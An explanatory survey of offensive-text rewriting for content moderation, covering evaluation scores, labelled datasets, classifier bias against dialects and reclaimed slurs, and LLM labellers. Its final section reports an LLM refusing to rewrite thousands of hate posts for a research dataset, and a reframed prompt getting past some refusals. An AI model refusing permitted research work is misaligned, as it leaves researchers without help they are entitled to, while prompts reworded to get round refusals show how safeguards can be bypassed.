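# Rewriting offensive posts into non-offensive text: methods, training data and risks for content moderation

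## What it means to rewrite an offensive post

Offensive-language correction is the task of rewriting an offensive text to make it inoffensive while keeping its message. It is part of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Researchers mostly intend it for content moderation, the policing of what users post on social networks, forums and game chats. Moderators already have other ways to handle an offensive post. Suppose someone writes on a town's message board, "This new bus timetable is crap, you idiots. The last bus leaves before my shift ends."

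The site can delete the post, which also removes the complaint about the last bus. It can mask the rude words with symbols: "This new bus timetable is ####, you ######. The last bus leaves before my shift ends." It can warn the author before publication that the wording may offend, and leave any change to the author. Or it can use a rewriter, a program or model that rewords the post: "This new bus timetable is bad. The last bus leaves before my shift ends."

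### What a rewrite has to achieve

The rewrite has to be inoffensive, say the same thing as the original and read fluently. These are the usual criteria of text style transfer, the wider field of changing a text's wording while keeping what it says. In their review of the field, *Text Style Transfer*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020) consider a system ineffective if it fails any one of them. They give the example of a system that has to make "the pasta tastes bad!" positive and returns "the movie is great!", which is positive and grammatical but no longer about pasta.

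Each demand is trivial to meet by itself. Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, who built an early rewriter at IBM, point out that copying the input keeps the content and the fluency but also the offence, while a lone keyword removes the offence and nearly everything else. The same goes for the bus post:

| Output | Inoffensive? | Same message? | Fluent? |
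|---|---|---|---|
| The original, copied | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Good morning, everyone." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "This new bus timetable is, you. The last bus leaves before my shift ends." | Yes | Mostly | No |
| "This new bus timetable is bad. The last bus leaves before my shift ends." | Yes | Yes, minus the insult | Yes |

Adding up marks for the three demands can hide a failure. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, warns of an "evasion trap", in which a rewrite that changes the subject loses the message but still scores well because it gets full marks for inoffensiveness and fluency. With the weights Wang uses to rank candidates (0.55 for inoffensiveness, 0.30 for the message, 0.15 for fluency), "Good morning, everyone" would get 0.70 out of 1. Wang's fix is to throw out any candidate below a set minimum for message and fluency before ranking the rest. To grade finished systems, researchers commonly multiply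 the three marks for each text, so that a single zero makes the product zero, and then average the products to get the joint score, or J.

On 100 English sentences, masking offensive keywords removed every listed offensive word but scored only 0.28 on J, against 0.66 for Wang's rewriter. Part of the gap arises because Wang's fluency check deducts points for visible traces of deletion, so masking could hardly score well on it. In a more informative comparison, Wang gave one text-generating model different instructions for another 100 sentences. When instructed to change only the offensive words, the model stayed close to the originals (a word overlap of 0.90), but only 59% of its outputs were free of listed offensive words. That share rose to 75% when the instruction was to recast hostility as firm, civil phrasing, while the overlap fell to 0.76. Part of that fall may be harmless, since a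 good paraphrase also changes words.

Researchers disagree on how much of a post counts as its message. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, ask a rewriter to keep only the non-toxic meaning. *Text Detoxification* (2025) sets a broader aim of preserving "the original stance and intent". Under the narrower definition, a rewriter can delete the insult in the bus post, but under the broader one the poster's anger at the planners is part of the message, so "whoever planned this did not think about late shifts" would be the better rewrite.

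The organisers of a 2025 competition avoided much of this trouble by limiting the inputs. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes one of the entries, the task covered only sentences that had obscene or offensive vocabulary as well as meaningful neutral content. The bus post would qualify, but many other offensive posts would not. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) mentions that rhetorical questions, comparisons, jokes and sarcasm can hurt without a swear word.

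### Names for the task

The label "offensive language correction" comes from reviews of text style transfer. Hu and colleagues use it for turning offensive sentences into non-offensive ones, which Toshevska and Gievska (2021), in *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning*, list as "transferring offensive to non-offensive text". Later papers mostly use "text detoxification" for the same task. The work Hu and colleagues list under offensive language correction is the IBM paper, which Hallinan and colleagues cite when they explain text detoxification.

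"Detoxification" can also mean lowering the risk that a language model produces toxic content, which is how Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use "text detoxification" in *CMD*. A chatbot can do this by answering a rude prompt with any polite reply, whereas a rewriter has to work on a given text and keep what it says. Hallinan and colleagues also draw this distinction.

The two kinds of work sometimes overlap. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a way to make a model less toxic by rewriting the toxic passages in its training text. The project page *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data* recommends the same use, and suggests passing a chatbot's replies through a rewriter so that the user sees only the neutral version.

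### The parts of a rewriter

Most rewriters, and most tests of them, use the same few components. One is a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be offensive. Developers train it on posts that people have labelled, adjusting it until its scores fit the labels. It should give the bus post a high score and the rewrite a low one.

To check the message, researchers turn each text into an embedding: a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two such lists, *a* and *b*, behave like arrows in space, and the cosine of the angle between them is

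cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where the top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows. This cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. It is a blunt instrument. Hu and colleagues left it out of their overall scores because two sentences can come out as close even when their content differs.

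To rewrite offensive posts, researchers used an encoder-decoder, a two-part neural network borrowed from machine translation. The encoder turns the input sentence into numbers, and the decoder produces a new sentence from them, word by word. The network translates from offensive to non-offensive English rather than between two languages.

As in translation, training is simplest with parallel data, which pairs each offensive text with a non-offensive rewrite. *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data* gives the pair "calm the f\*\*k down" and "Please calm your nerves". Such datasets are scarce because somebody has to write the second half of every pair. Non-parallel data consist of offensive and non-offensive texts that are not matched to one another. A developer can gather millions of these texts by running a classifier over old posts, but the offensive ones don't come with correct rewrites.

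A large language model, or LLM, is a very large neural network that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. It can often rewrite a post from a written instruction (a prompt) alone, without any examples. Developers can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one job. Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* that prompting gives good results and fine-tuning gives significantly better ones.

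In *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026) combined nearly all of these parts for Tatar, a Turkic language with little training data. They fine-tuned an existing multilingual model on pairs they had machine-translated from Russian. For each post, the model produced 180 candidate rewrites, and the system kept the one with the best combined score from a toxicity classifier and cosine similarity.

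On a standard Tatar test set, this system scored 0.98 for inoffensiveness and 0.86 for similarity to the original. Deleting the words on a list scored 0.78 and 0.90. GPT-5 Chat, an older OpenAI model working from a prompt, scored 0.90 and 0.73, so it removed more of the offensiveness than the list did but strayed further from the original. Human rewrites scored higher than all three on both measures, at 1.00 and 0.94. The system's scores are probably inflated, because Alimova and colleagues chose among candidate rewrites with the same similarity model, and apparently the same classifier, that produced the scores.

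### Word filters

Sites were altering their users' words long before these rewriting methods existed. A word filter is a script that scans each post for strings on a list and replaces them with symbols, blanks or a milder word such as "heck"; some filters block the whole post. The simplest filters ignore context, so a ban on "butt" turns "butter" into "####er". Users who know the list get round it with spaces, symbols and deliberate misspellings. Administrators can tighten the filter, but it then catches more innocent phrases.

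A plain filter removes the offensive word but does not repair the sentence around it, and that repair is most of the work of rewriting. When Alimova and colleagues had annotators clean up 701 offensive Tatar posts with as few changes as possible, deleting the offensive word was enough for only 60. The rest needed at least some rewording. Some systems went further than filtering without using machine learning. Troiano and colleagues describe one from 2017 that paraphrased Chinese profanity using hand-written rules, which could not carry over to another language.

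### Where a rewriter can act

A rewriter can work on the author's draft, on the message in transit or on the reader's screen.

Before a post is published, a program can suggest a new wording, which the author accepts, edits or rejects. Mukherjee and colleagues describe using rewriting this way, to offer a more polite version of the message. The system in *DetoxLLM* (2024) also gives the user an explanation of why it classifies the text as toxic. If it classifies the text as impossible to detoxify, it displays a warning that the meaning may change.

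A program that rewrites messages in transit changes them after the author sends them and before anyone receives them, so every recipient gets the new wording. The game platform Roblox rephrases profanity this way in its new chat filter, announced in *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026).

When the rewriting happens on the reader's screen, the site keeps the post as the author wrote it, and the program rewords it only for readers who want that. Someone at the bus company could read a week of complaints in polite form while everyone else on the message board saw the originals.

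Who knows about a rewrite depends on where it happens. An author who accepts a suggested rewrite knows exactly what was posted under their name. A reader who has turned on a rewriting tool at least knows that the wording may not be the author's. If the post is changed between author and reader, neither may know unless the service tells them.

### The case for rewriting over deletion

Proponents of rewriting usually start from the limits of detection. Researchers have spent years on detecting offensive posts, but Mukherjee and colleagues object that detection doesn't provide a tool for rewriting them. *DetoxLLM* goes further and argues that detection, taken literally, allows only deletion. This is a slight overstatement, since a site can also mask a post or flag it to its author, but neither produces a non-offensive version of the text.

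Melnyk and colleagues argue that readers may prefer a polite version of an offensive message to losing the message altogether. They also suggest that people may well drop the profanity if they learn that their post will be blocked and are offered an acceptable version at the same time. The claim about readers seems plausible, but the paper has no evidence for its prediction about how people who post would behave, because its experiments evaluated rewritten sentences and involved no users.

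Others emphasize preserving speech and conversation. Alimova and colleagues present rewriting as an alternative to censorship by deletion. *TextDetox CLEF 2024*, the invitation to an earlier competition, criticizes social networks for usually just blocking toxic texts. Roblox says that strings of # symbols are hard to follow and interrupt play.

All of these arguments assume that the post contains something besides abuse and that the rewriter keeps it. The bus post clearly contains more than abuse, because its second sentence is a useful complaint with nothing rude in it. If a post consists only of "you idiots", deleting it loses no information, and a rewriter would have to invent a meaning for it.

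The assumption that a rewrite preserves the original meaning can also fail. *Text Detoxification* criticises the *DetoxLLM* system for retaining little of that meaning, although it removes toxicity effectively. This can be worse than deletion. Symbols in place of text show readers that something is missing, and a deleted post attributes nothing to its author, but a fluent rewrite with the wrong message looks like an ordinary post and carries the author's name. Wang, who favours rewriting, therefore warns that a rewriter that fails to preserve the author's stance and factual claims can amount to "covert censorship".

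## Labelling posts as offensive before rewriting

A rewriter changes every post it receives, so something else has to select the offensive ones first. On a live site, a word list, a human moderator or a model can label each post as offensive or inoffensive, and only the offensive ones go to the rewriter. Developers also need labels earlier, to sort the old posts they use to train a rewriter. Labelling mistakes are hard to repair later, because an abusive post labelled inoffensive stays as it is and a harmless post labelled offensive is rewritten needlessly.

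### Word lists

The simplest way to label a post is to look for words on a list. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) showed how well this works when they built a dataset for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They took terms from Hatebase, an online database of words that internet users had identified as hate speech, and searched Twitter for people who had used them. From those people's tweets, they drew about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) then labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither.

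A majority of the workers labelled only 5% of the tweets as hate speech, so the Hatebase word list was a poor detector of hate speech. It was much better at finding offensive language in general, because the majority labelled another 76% of the tweets "offensive". Some harmless tweets were in the sample because the list includes everyday words such as "bird" and "charlie".

These figures cover only tweets that contain a listed word. A word list misses every insult that contains none of its words. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) add in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that lists also fail on paraphrases and dialect.

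### Crowd labels and the main datasets

Most toxicity classifiers learn from posts that crowd workers have labelled. Davidson's tweets are one widely used source. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that works on online abuse, released several others, including one with about 160,000 English comments for training. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a much larger one, Civil Comments, with 1.8 million comments from online forums. Raters labelled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. For 450,000 comments, raters also noted which groups the comment mentioned, such as women or Muslims, so that researchers can check whether a classifier is harsher on comments about some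 groups.

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, built the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which labels whether a tweet is offensive, whether an offensive tweet insults or threatens anyone, and, if it does, whether the target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. Profanity alone makes a tweet offensive, so one about the "worst experience of my f\*\*\*ing life" is labelled offensive but untargeted. The dataset became a standard test after it was used in a competition. About 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results, according to *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019).

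*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is the most useful of these datasets for rewriting because it records which words the annotators objected to. It contains posts from Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority found a post hateful or offensive, workers also highlighted the words that justified the label. They highlighted an average of between five and six words in these posts, and the average post in the whole dataset had 23 words.

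| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Offensive or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's tweets | 24,802 | Hate speech, offensive, neither | 81% |
| Civil Comments | 1.8 million | Four steps from "very toxic" to "not toxic" | 8% |
| OLID | 14,100 | Offensive or not, targeted or not, type of target | 33% |
| HateXplain | 20,148 | Hateful, offensive, normal, plus target group and marked words | 57% |

The last column mostly reflects how the researchers searched for posts. Zampieri and colleagues, for instance, wanted about 30% of their tweets to be offensive, so they searched for political terms and phrases such as "you are", which turn up more abuse than a random sample would.

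OLID and Jigsaw also use different criteria for their labels. If someone removed "you idiots" from the bus post in the previous section but left "crap", the post would still be offensive under OLID's rules, provided the annotators counted "crap" as profanity. A Jigsaw rater could well decide it wasn't toxic, since few people would leave a conversation over it. By choosing a dataset, a developer therefore also decides whether the rewriter should remove swearing as well as hostility.

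### How far annotators agree

Annotators disagree even when they have the same instructions. In OLID, two annotators gave a tweet the same labels on all three questions only about 60% of the time, and a third annotator settled the rest. In HateXplain, the three workers each chose a different label for 919 posts, nearly 5% of the total, and Mathew and colleagues left those posts out of their analysis. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marked words, so annotators agreed only slightly more on where the offence lay than on whether a post was offensive.

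Majority voting hides most disagreement between annotators from the classifier. In Davidson's data, a majority of annotators labelled 76% of tweets offensive, but all annotators did so for only 53%. For hate speech, the figures are 5% and 1.3%. A tweet that one in three annotators found harmless gets the same training label as one that all of them found offensive.

### The labels in the first rewriting corpora

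Davidson and colleagues used their tweets to train a classifier. It uses evidence such as words, short word sequences and parts of speech to estimate the probability of each of the three categories, then picks the most probable one. Its overall precision, the share of its labels that were right, was 0.91, and its overall recall, the share of each category that it found, was 0.90. For hate speech, precision was only 0.44 and recall 0.61. These figures may be too high, because the final version labelled the same tweets it had been trained on. The classifier also mislabelled a gay man's tweet that welcomed an openly gay actor's lead role in a major film. It put the tweet with the hateful or offensive ones, apparently because it contained words for gay people.

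A year later, Melnyk and colleagues used this classifier to label the first rewriting corpora. Their 2018 rewriter learned from unmatched offensive and non-offensive sentences, and they needed far more text than they could pay people to read. They ran Davidson's classifier over an existing collection of tweets and another of Reddit posts about politics, which they split into sentences because the posts were long. They then removed duplicates and kept texts of 2 to 15 words. This left 58,642 offensive and 1,962,224 non-offensive tweets for training, along with 224,319 offensive and 7,096,473 non-offensive Reddit sentences. The classifier had labelled about 3% of each collection as offensive.

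The labels on those nine million texts therefore derive from crowd workers' opinions about tweets containing words from Hatebase, a list compiled by internet users. The classifier learned from these tweets, which were mostly offensive, but then had to sort ordinary text, most of which was inoffensive and contained no Hatebase term. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless tweets, that would be about 20,000 tweets, a third of the tweets labelled offensive. Melnyk and colleagues do not give the actual error rate, and they used the same classifier to grade their rewriter.

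### Thresholds and base rates

The same arithmetic causes trouble on a live site, which has to choose a threshold, the classifier score above which a post goes to the rewriter. Suppose the site has a million posts, of which 20,000 (2%) are offensive, and at the chosen threshold the classifier catches 90% of the offensive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then sends the rewriter 18,000 offensive posts and 49,000 inoffensive ones, so about 73% of the rewrites would change an inoffensive post.

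In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are offensive (the base rate), *r* the share of offensive posts the classifier catches and *f* the share of inoffensive posts it wrongly flags, then

share of rewrites that hit inoffensive posts = (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, nearly everything depends on *f*. In this example, *f* would have to fall below about 1.8% before even half of the rewrites went to posts that needed them. The site can lower *f* by raising the threshold, but it then misses more abuse. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical:

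| Threshold | Offensive posts caught | Inoffensive posts flagged | Correct rewrites | Needless rewrites | Needless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| Medium | 75% | 1% | 15,000 | 9,800 | 40% |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 980 | 9% |

At the high threshold, the rewriter leaves nearly all harmless posts unchanged, but also half of the abusive ones. The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged post. A low threshold may be tolerable when the program only suggests a rewrite, because the author can dismiss a needless suggestion with one click. A program that silently changes posts in transit needs a much higher one.

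Test results can hide the problem because the labelled datasets contain much more abuse than most sites do. On a test set with the same share of offensive texts as Davidson's, only about 1% of the low-threshold classifier's flags would be wrong. At the 8% base rate of Civil Comments, 39% would be wrong. A developer should ask for the false-positive rate and apply it to the site's own base rate.

Raising the threshold also works only if offensive posts score higher than inoffensive ones. Borkan and colleagues tested this on an early version of Jigsaw's classifier, using simple artificial sentences. They calculated how often a toxic sentence without a given identity word scored higher than a harmless sentence with it. The toxic sentence scored higher 57% of the time for "gay" and 43% for "homosexual", compared with 50% expected by chance. No threshold can correctly separate sentences that the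 classifier has ranked in the wrong order. A later version, trained on additional harmless sentences containing such words, reached 84% and 91%.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

Classifiers wrongly flag some groups' posts more often than others'. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a new classifier on Davidson's tweets and compared its errors by dialect, which they estimated from each tweet's vocabulary. Among tweets that crowdworkers had not found offensive, the classifier labelled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. They also tested Jigsaw's Perspective API, which gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the equivalent "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the phrase as harmless. A rewriter that changed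 the second sentence into the first would remove the dialect from a sentence that contained no insult.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them, not only in Davidson's data.

This casts doubt on the 2018 Twitter corpus, because Melnyk and colleagues sorted it with a classifier trained on the same labels. Their classifier was simpler than the one Sap and colleagues trained, so the exact percentages may not apply. But the tweets it labelled offensive probably included many harmless ones in African American English, and a rewriter trained on those would learn to treat the dialect as part of the offence.

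Part of the bias comes from the annotators. Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and scored the answers 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. The average was 0.55 for workers who saw only the tweet and 0.44 for those who were also told its likely dialect. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment does not show how much of the bias better instructions would remove. Still, telling annotators the likely dialect is an easy change to make when collecting labels.

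Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, are even harder to label. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss HateCheck, a set of test sentences. Four models from around 2021 correctly labelled only 18% to 40% of its harmless reclaimed slurs but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but little friendly use of slurs.

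Their tests suggest that newer systems still have this problem. They tested five open systems, including two current language models built for moderation, on pairs of similarly worded hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse at telling the two apart than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems improved in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Sabadin and colleagues also warn against solving over-flagging by raising the threshold for one dialect, because its speakers would get less protection from abuse.

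### Perspective API and its closure

For almost a decade, many researchers left labelling decisions to Perspective API, the free Jigsaw service that scored those two sentences. It gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with further scores for attributes such as threats, insults and profanity. It launched in 2017, eventually covered 18 languages, and at its peak processed 500 million requests a day, including comments for the New York Times. Jigsaw is shutting it down on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, there is now less demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February and is offering no direct help with moving to a replacement.

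Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, examined 241 papers that used or studied the service and argue that researchers came to depend on a tool they could neither inspect nor control. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers that researchers could cite, a problem that *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) had already raised, so the same text could get different scores at different times. When researchers rescored a standard collection of 100,000 text snippets with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number of toxic snippets by 49%.

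The scores were also easy to misread. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw adjusted them to a test set in which half the texts were toxic, so a score of 0.7 did not mean a 70% chance of toxicity on a site where 2% of posts are toxic. Many studies still used 0.7 as their threshold, often without saying so. *Toxic Bias* reports that Perspective also gave German text significantly higher toxicity scores than text in other languages.

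Outsiders could measure such biases but not explain them. The team behind Perspective API had published research showing that raters' identities affect how they label comments about identity, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw never documented who had labelled the service's training data.

They worry most about circularity, because researchers used Perspective to label training data, to filter toxic text out of language models' training data, and to grade the finished models. If Perspective misclassified a dialect as abuse, a model that had learned the same error would score well for it.

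Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective outperformed academic hate-speech models in realistic tests, and that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be worse, but outsiders could not tell. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or publicly downloadable models with fixed version numbers. They also ask researchers who label posts with an LLM to publish its settings and instructions.

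### Language models as labellers

LLMs are the obvious replacement, since they can label posts from a prompt alone, but early results were unimpressive. In *Offensive Lang*, Das, Rahgouy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label 8,270 short sentences about groups such as vegans and waitresses, and its answers matched the human majority 73.3% of the time. The dataset's final labels mark about 79% of the sentences as offensive, so answering "offensive" every time would have done better. GPT-3.5 labelled some sentences offensive that the human majority did not, and the reverse also happened. For example, only the humans found "I don't like the way you cleared the table; it was too abrupt" rude to a waitress.

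Newer models tend to mislabel non-toxic comments as toxic when they contain "you". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) compared LLM labels with the crowd's on 1.25 million Civil Comments posts. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd rater, judged against the majority of the others, flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

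Yue and Vance give two good reasons to doubt that Haiku flags comments full of "you" more often simply because they are ruder in ways the crowd overlooked. The pattern was almost as strong in comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting, where the share Haiku flagged rose from 8% to 43%. When Yue and Vance changed only "you" to "they" in clearly harmless replies from deeper in a discussion, the share flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

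On a sample of about 60,000 comments, Haiku flagged 65% of those the crowd called toxic and 18.8% of the rest. Because only 7.5% of the sample was toxic, nearly four in five of the flagged comments were ones the crowd had not called toxic. This is even worse than in the invented example of the site with a million posts.

A stricter threshold reduces the number of false flags but not the bias. Yue and Vance made seven LLMs flag only as many comments as the crowd had, and each still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to did not help either. In a rewriting service, polite replies would therefore go to the rewriter more often than equally polite opening comments, because people say "you" when they answer each other. The rewriter could also avoid a flag by changing "you" to "they" and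 leaving the insult in place.

More detailed instructions may not fix such errors. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested Perspective and eight other systems, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. None of the systems' labels reliably matched these judgements, and all the systems did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Chance and Chang also tried adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. Some systems did not respond to the definitions at all, and in the others the definitions changed the explanations more than the labels. The test was limited because the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and some of the moderation systems could only answer "safe" or "unsafe", which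 Chance and Chang had to translate into a verdict on the slur.

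## Deciding which offensive posts can be rewritten

A site that has labelled a post offensive still has to decide whether an inoffensive version of it exists. Compare two posts on the town's message board:

- "The damn bus was late again."
- "People from the next village are too stupid to read a timetable."

A complaint that contains "damn" is easy to rewrite, because removing the word leaves the complaint intact. A post whose only claim is an insult to a whole village is harder, even if it has no swear words. Softening it to "People from the next village struggle with timetables" still insults them. "Some people struggle with timetables" insults nobody, but it is not the claim the poster made.

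*DetoxLLM* calls this problem "non-detoxifiability". It mostly affects posts that are implicitly offensive because of their claim, sarcasm or context. When the offence is explicit, a rewriter can often remove the offensive words.

A rough test of whether an offensive post can be rewritten is to remove the insult and see whether the author still has something to say. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to rewrite offensive English sentences. The workers rewrote "so why would anyone believe this moron?" by changing "moron" to "person", but none of those who tried could rewrite "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise". Both sentences call someone stupid, but in the first the insult only identifies the man, and the question about believing him works without it. In the second, calling people stupid is the whole point.

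### The 2024 competition's rule

PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024) describes a competition in nine languages that covered only explicitly offensive texts with meaningful neutral content. In one sample pair, "what a chicken cr\*p excuse for a reason" becomes "what a bad excuse for a reason". The organisers excluded sarcasm, passive aggression, and texts that expressed direct hate towards a group and had no neutral content. They did so because they considered it difficult to make the intent of such texts non-toxic, and not just the wording. The 2025 competition also covered only explicit offence with meaningful neutral content.

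This rule makes sense for a competition, which needs inputs that can reasonably be rewritten. But a high score then shows only that a system can clean up sentences someone has already judged suitable. The rule is also stricter than a site needs. For example, "Brilliant work, planners. The last bus leaves before my shift ends" is sarcastic, but a rewriter could drop the first sentence and keep the complaint about the bus.

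In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) describe how the competition's data was created. Their criterion is slightly different. They accept vulgar or profane texts even if the overall message is toxic, provided it involves no "deep insults" or hate towards people. Annotators still have to judge how deep an insult is.

### How much material drops out

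Several teams recorded how many offensive texts they started with and how many usable rewrites they got. The English figures come from Logacheva and colleagues, and the German, Hindi and Arabic figures from Dementieva and colleagues. The Japanese figure comes from Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, which covers the following year's competition.

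| Texts | Considered | With a usable rewrite | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Jigsaw comments | 7,000 | 3,054 | 44% |
| English, Reddit | 7,000 | 4,947 | 71% |
| English, Twitter | 7,000 | 4,609 | 66% |
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Japanese, anonymous forum | 3,488 | 600 | 17% |

Not all of the missing texts were impossible to rewrite. Workers on the English data could also skip a sentence because it was meaningless or wasn't offensive. For example, nobody managed to rewrite "some stinks cannot be unstunk", which workers found unclear, or "this idea seems to be a rather ignorant one", which they found harmless. Other workers then rejected rewrites that were still offensive or had changed the meaning, so poor rewrites also lowered the totals. The Japanese annotator skipped some sentences because they weren't offensive,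 but skipped most of the missing ones because they were offensive from start to finish.

The differences between the English sources fit the idea that swearing is easier to rewrite than other offensive content. Deleting or replacing common swear words made up 28% of the workers' edits to Reddit sentences and 22% for Twitter, but only 3% for the Jigsaw comments, which had the lowest share of usable rewrites. Three sources are too few to prove the connection.

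Some other figures don't show what share of posts can be rewritten. For Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, the 2025 organisers report 600 rewritable posts from a pool of 4,824, but they stopped collecting at 600, so the rest of the pool may contain many more. The 2024 Amharic and Chinese collections end at exactly 1,000, which suggests that they had a target too.

For the French data, the team first asked an LLM, Meta's Llama 3.1, whether each sentence could be rewritten. According to Dementieva and colleagues' 2025 overview, Llama rejected about half of the Reddit sentences that Perspective API had scored 75 or more out of 100 for toxicity, and only 22% of those scored between 50 and 75. If the model was right, rewriting is least useful for the most toxic posts. But no human checked the rejected sentences, and the model may have rejected them for their strong language rather than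 for a lack of content.

### Why hate labels don't answer the question

De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025), in *DETOXIFY-IT*, found that labels such as "toxic" and "hate speech" were a poor guide to whether a site should rewrite a post or block it. They were building the first Italian dataset of offensive posts and rewrites, and started with tweets that earlier researchers had labelled as hateful or not hateful towards women or LGBTQIA+ people.

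Those labels record whether a tweet attacks a group, while a toxicity label records how rude or hostile it is. A tweet that calls someone a "f\*cking legend" is profane but not hateful, and it is very easy to rewrite. Some of the hateful tweets, however, were so extreme that they had no inoffensive equivalent.

De Ruvo and colleagues therefore added a filter based on Perspective's scores. They kept tweets with a toxicity score between 0.15 and 0.7, and removed any that scored above 0.5 for identity attack or above 0.2 for threat. They also discarded tweets labelled as sexual harassment, dominance or discredit, three of the categories in the misogyny data. Experts then reviewed the remaining tweets by hand. This was wise, because such scores can miss offence that has no rude tone. For example, a tweet that wished a woman a happy Tuesday and then addressed her by her breast size got low scores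 for both threat and identity attack.

The final dataset has 400 tweets and 200 Wikipedia comments. Three native speakers rewrote them, deleting words only when they could find no neutral paraphrase, and kept going until they agreed on every sentence. Many of the rewrites are still angry. In one, an obscene send-off became "get out of my face" (translated into English). On a scale based on Perspective's toxicity scores, where 1 is inoffensive, the human rewrites in the test set averaged 0.68, compared with 0.42 for the originals. Even though the posts were chosen for their suitability, the annotators removed only part of the measured toxicity, presumably because they considered the anger part of the message.

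### Rewriting hate speech anyway

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, worked with the material that the competitions exclude. They gathered 11,905 English posts labelled as hate speech from four existing datasets, including HateXplain and Davidson's tweets, and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite them. The same model then checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and whether it was still toxic. The final dataset, ParaDeHate, has 8,276 pairs and cost $3.39 to make.

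The model refused to rewrite 4,103 of the posts. A longer prompt, which presented the task as promoting respectful communication, got it to rewrite 474 of them. The remaining refusals account for the entire drop from 11,905 posts to 8,276, so the checks on meaning and toxicity seem not to have rejected any rewrites. Strict checks would very likely have rejected some of the thousands of rewritten hate posts, but a model is unlikely to be strict when checking its own rewrites.

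The model's refusals mainly reflect its safety training, and a new prompt reversed more than a tenth of them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the texts it keeps refusing may be meaningless or impossible to make non-offensive, which may be true of some.

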